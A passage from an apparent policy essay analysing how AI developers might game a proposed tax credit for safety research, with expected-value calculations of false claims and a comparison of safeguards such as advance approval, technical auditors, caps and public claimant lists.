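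A developer could also set up a safety subsidiary and have it pay the parent company inflated rent for chips. The single-taxpayer rule for companies under common control would mostly prevent this, because it ignores payments between them. But the rule wouldn't cover minority stakes, and several cloud providers own such stakes in developers that rent their chips. A provider with a 30 percent stake could overcharge a developer by $10 million for safety computing and take $10 million off the bill for everything else. Neither company would lose anything before tax, and the developer would collect another $2.5 million in credit.

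Auditors could compare the two prices with what the provider charges other customers, but disputes over prices between related companies can take years. In May 2025, the Tax Court ruled in a dispute over Facebook's 2010 taxes. It valued the intellectual property that Facebook had transferred to its foreign subsidiaries at $7.79 billion, $1.48 billion more than the company had reported.

A company that receives grants could also charge the same work to both the grant and the credit. A rule against this is hard to enforce, because the IRS and the grant-giving agency don't normally see each other's records. Both agencies could require companies to report the work under the same project number.

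AI tools have made the paperwork behind all of these methods easier to produce. The IRS was already complaining in its *Research Credit Claims Audit Techniques Guide (RCCATG)* (2008) that large claims, many of them prepared as ready-made studies, arrived late and drained its audit resources. Roberson and colleagues, who advise companies on such audits, report that examiners now look for generic AI-written summaries and for descriptions that don't match the company's own records.

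### Whether gaming a modest credit would be irrational

Most of the methods above need little more than a spreadsheet, so Arbel's argument about elaborate schemes applies less to them. Arbel argues that using such schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational, partly because discovery could damage a company's reputation.

Whether a false claim pays depends on the chance that the government detects it and on the penalty. Let *T* be the tax that the claim saves, *p* the chance of detection and *f* the penalty as a share of the tax:

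- if nobody detects the claim, the company keeps *T*
- if the government detects it, the company repays *T* and pays a penalty of *fT*
- expected gain = *T* × [1 − *p* × (1 + *f*)]

A company profits on average from a false claim if the probability of detection, *p*, is less than 1/(1 + *f*), where *f* is the penalty as a fraction of the credit wrongly claimed. The usual US penalty for a careless or substantial underpayment is 20 percent, so false claims are profitable on average unless the government detects more than 1/1.2, or about 83 percent, of them.

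| Penalty on top of repayment | Detection needed to make a false claim unprofitable | Expected gain on a false $1 million saving if detection is 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $600,000 |
| 20 percent | 83% | $520,000 |
| 40 percent | 71% | $440,000 |
| 75 percent, the US rate for civil fraud | 57% | $300,000 |
| 200 percent | 33% | −$200,000 |

Suppose the $40 million developer relabels $10 million of capability research as safety research, which saves it $1.975 million in tax. If the IRS audited 80 percent of claims, about the share GAO found for the research credit, and auditors recognised the relabelled work half the time, the chance of detection would be 40 percent. With a 20 percent penalty, the developer would gain about $1 million on average. If auditors recognised the relabelled work every time, the chance of detection would rise to 80 percent, and the developer would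 still come out slightly ahead on average.

The calculation assumes that the company cares only about the average result, that a false claim costs nothing to prepare or defend, that the government always recovers the full amount, and that interest cancels the benefit of holding the money in the meantime. It leaves out criminal charges and damage to the company's reputation.

Some of these assumptions make gaming look too attractive. If preparing the claim costs 5 percent of the tax saved and defending it after detection costs 20 percent, the detection rate needed to make gaming unprofitable falls from 83 to 68 percent. Damage to the company's reputation could matter far more. With detection at 40 percent, losing $2.6 million in business after being caught would cancel the expected gain of the developer in the example. That is very little for a company whose business depends on being trusted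 about safety, so Arbel could easily be right about claims that become public.

But tax returns are confidential. The Times learned about Meta's data-centre claims two years after the claims began, and it had help from people inside the company. Most discoveries end in a private adjustment, so the company avoids embarrassment.

Other assumptions make gaming look riskier than it is. A company can usually avoid the penalty if it acted in good faith and had a reasonable argument for its claim, and such arguments are easy to find in safety research. Large companies can also negotiate, and Folha de S.Paulo notes that they often come out ahead even when the IRS challenges an aggressive claim. If the IRS settled for half the disputed tax plus a 20 percent penalty on that half, the company would keep 40 percent of the saving even if detection were certain.

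Large companies also have reason to game the credit. A $2 million saving is trivial to a chief executive, but it would pay the salaries of several tax staff whose job is to find such savings. If a developer spent $1 billion a year on safety research, relabelling $100 million of other work as safety research would save it about $20 million. A modest credit rate reduces the incentive to do this but doesn't remove it.

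### Which safeguards would work

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | Capability projects described as safety research | False costs within an approved project | Delay and specialist reviewers |
| Project-level reporting | Staff or chips counted twice, or costs out of proportion to the work | A false account that is consistent | Record-keeping |
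| Technical auditors | Routine testing and shared computing claimed as research | Projects they don't examine | Scarce, expensive staff |
| Caps | Enormous claims for one person or company | Many small false claims | No incentive for spending above the cap |
| Public lists of claimants | Claims that employees, rivals or reporters know are false | Costs that outsiders can't see | Competitors learn about some projects |
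| Repayment after a safety failure | No false claims directly | False claims by companies that have no accident | A less certain credit |
| Higher penalties | Deliberate fraud that auditors can prove | Claims with an arguable legal basis | Some honest companies stop claiming |

Advance approval settles whether a project meets the definition of safety research, the point on which a company can most easily claim an honest mistake. The IRS already offers something similar in prefiling agreements, which let a company settle how the rules apply to its research before it files its return, for the current year and up to four more. For a safety credit, a two-year approval would be safer, because a method that is experimental in the first year may be an ordinary part of product development by the third.

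Project-level reporting depends on records made while the work is being done, and in *George* the Tax Court allowed only the expenses that the producer could support with such records. A safety credit could go further and require each developer to send the government a short plan when a project starts. A company could then claim the credit in April for $10 million of capability research only if it had already described that work as safety research in a plan the previous year.

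Technical auditors are the most important addition, and the IRS is short of them. It lost about 27 percent of its workforce in 2025. Roberson and colleagues cite a ProPublica report that the agency had cut 120 of the roughly 260 engineering jobs in its large-business division. They say the volume of audits hasn't changed much, but relatively junior engineers now lead more of them, often with little experience of the industry. An AI developer could probably persuade such an auditor that almost any experiment was about safety.

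A team of ten specialists at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year. If 20 developers each claimed a $10 million credit and a tenth of the total was false, the team would pay for itself by finding a fifth of the $20 million in false claims. Chen and colleagues found that concentrating checks on fewer companies makes relabelling more costly for each of them. HMRC handled 55,325 claims from small and medium-sized companies for 2022–23, but a safety credit might have only a few dozen large claimants, so auditors could examine all of them every year.

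Caps are easy to administer. A $1 million limit on how much of any one person's pay can count, for example, would have blocked nearly all of the Zuckerberg claim without anyone deciding whether he invented News Feed. A cap on each company's total credit protects the budget but weakens the incentive. With a $10 million cap, a developer spending $1 billion on safety research would collect the full $10 million and get no further credit for spending more.

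A public list of claimants and their projects, which a publication rule would need anyway, would make Arbel's point about reputation much stronger, especially if it included the amounts. It would also help safety researchers, the people most likely to recognise a false claim. If they had never heard of a project that supposedly employed 30 people in their field, they would know something was wrong. The IRS can already pay whistleblowers 15 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases, but employees rarely know what their company has claimed.

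The 75 percent penalty applies only if the IRS can prove fraud, which is difficult when the definition of safety research is vague. Congress could keep the 20 percent penalty for disagreements over the definition and set a higher one for specific acts that are easier to prove, such as altering a project's records or hiding a related company.

### Taking back the credit after a safety failure

In the draft that Narotzki reviewed, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel proposed taking back tax benefits after significant safety failures. That gives a developer another reason to be careful, but it is a poor defence against gaming because it depends on whether an accident happens. A company could fill its whole claim with other work relabelled as safety research and keep all of the credit if it had no accident. The rule would also take the credit from a company that did excellent research but had a failure the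 research couldn't have prevented.

The amount repaid is also poorly matched to the fault. Suppose two developers cause the same accident. One has claimed $50 million in credits over five years and must repay it, while the other did no safety research, claimed nothing and owes nothing. A surcharge on both would avoid this if the law based it on the harm rather than on past credits.

Requiring repayment after a serious failure would only slightly reduce the credit's value to a developer that thinks failure unlikely. If the chance of a serious failure is 1 percent a year and the developer would then repay $50 million, the expected cost is $500,000 a year, against a $10 million credit. The larger danger may be that the developer would hide a failure so it could keep the money. Requiring repayment makes more sense when a developer conceals an incident or breaks its published safety commitments,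 because an investigator can prove either one without deciding whether the developer's research was good enough.

### When checks drive away honest claimants

Every safeguard also adds costs for honest companies, and the burden is proportionally heaviest for small ones. If the paperwork for a claim costs $60,000, it would use up 0.6 percent of a $10 million credit, but 60 percent of the $100,000 credit for a start-up that spends $400,000 on safety research. The start-up might not bother to claim. Chen and colleagues think certification costs explain why some companies in China just below the research threshold didn't try to reach it, despite the large tax cut for doing so.

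Britain may have lost some honest claimants as well as false ones. The number of claims from small and medium-sized companies fell by about 23 percent between 2021–22 and 2022–23, from 71,905 to 55,325. Much of that fall was probably welcome, since nearly a third of sampled claims contained no qualifying research. But an owner who hears that HMRC is challenging many small companies may drop a valid claim to avoid the trouble, and the totals don't show how many of the lost claims were valid.

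Large companies have also complained about the new US reporting form. Some run thousands of projects and estimate their research costs from a statistical sample, as auditors often do. The form's instructions would require them to report on every project, including those outside the sample. An IRS official said in March 2026 that the instructions were wrong on this point and that the agency would revise them.

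Severe penalties can discourage honest research that falls near the edge of the definition. Suppose a project would earn a $250,000 credit, and an honest company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the IRS will wrongly reject it. If the penalty is 20 percent of the credit, claiming it is worth $220,000 on average. If the penalty is 200 percent, claiming it is worth $175,000, and a cautious company might leave its most unusual projects out of its claim, which may be the ones most worth subsidizing.

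Checks should depend on the size of the claim. Companies claiming less than, say, $250,000 could file a two-page description of each project and face a random audit, while large developers would submit project plans and have an annual technical audit. The IRS already exempts some smaller filers from its new project-level reporting. A lighter track would attract some false claims, as Britain's did, so the random audits should begin in the first year. HMRC's first estimate of error and fraud covered 2019–20, nearly two decades after Britain introduced the relief.
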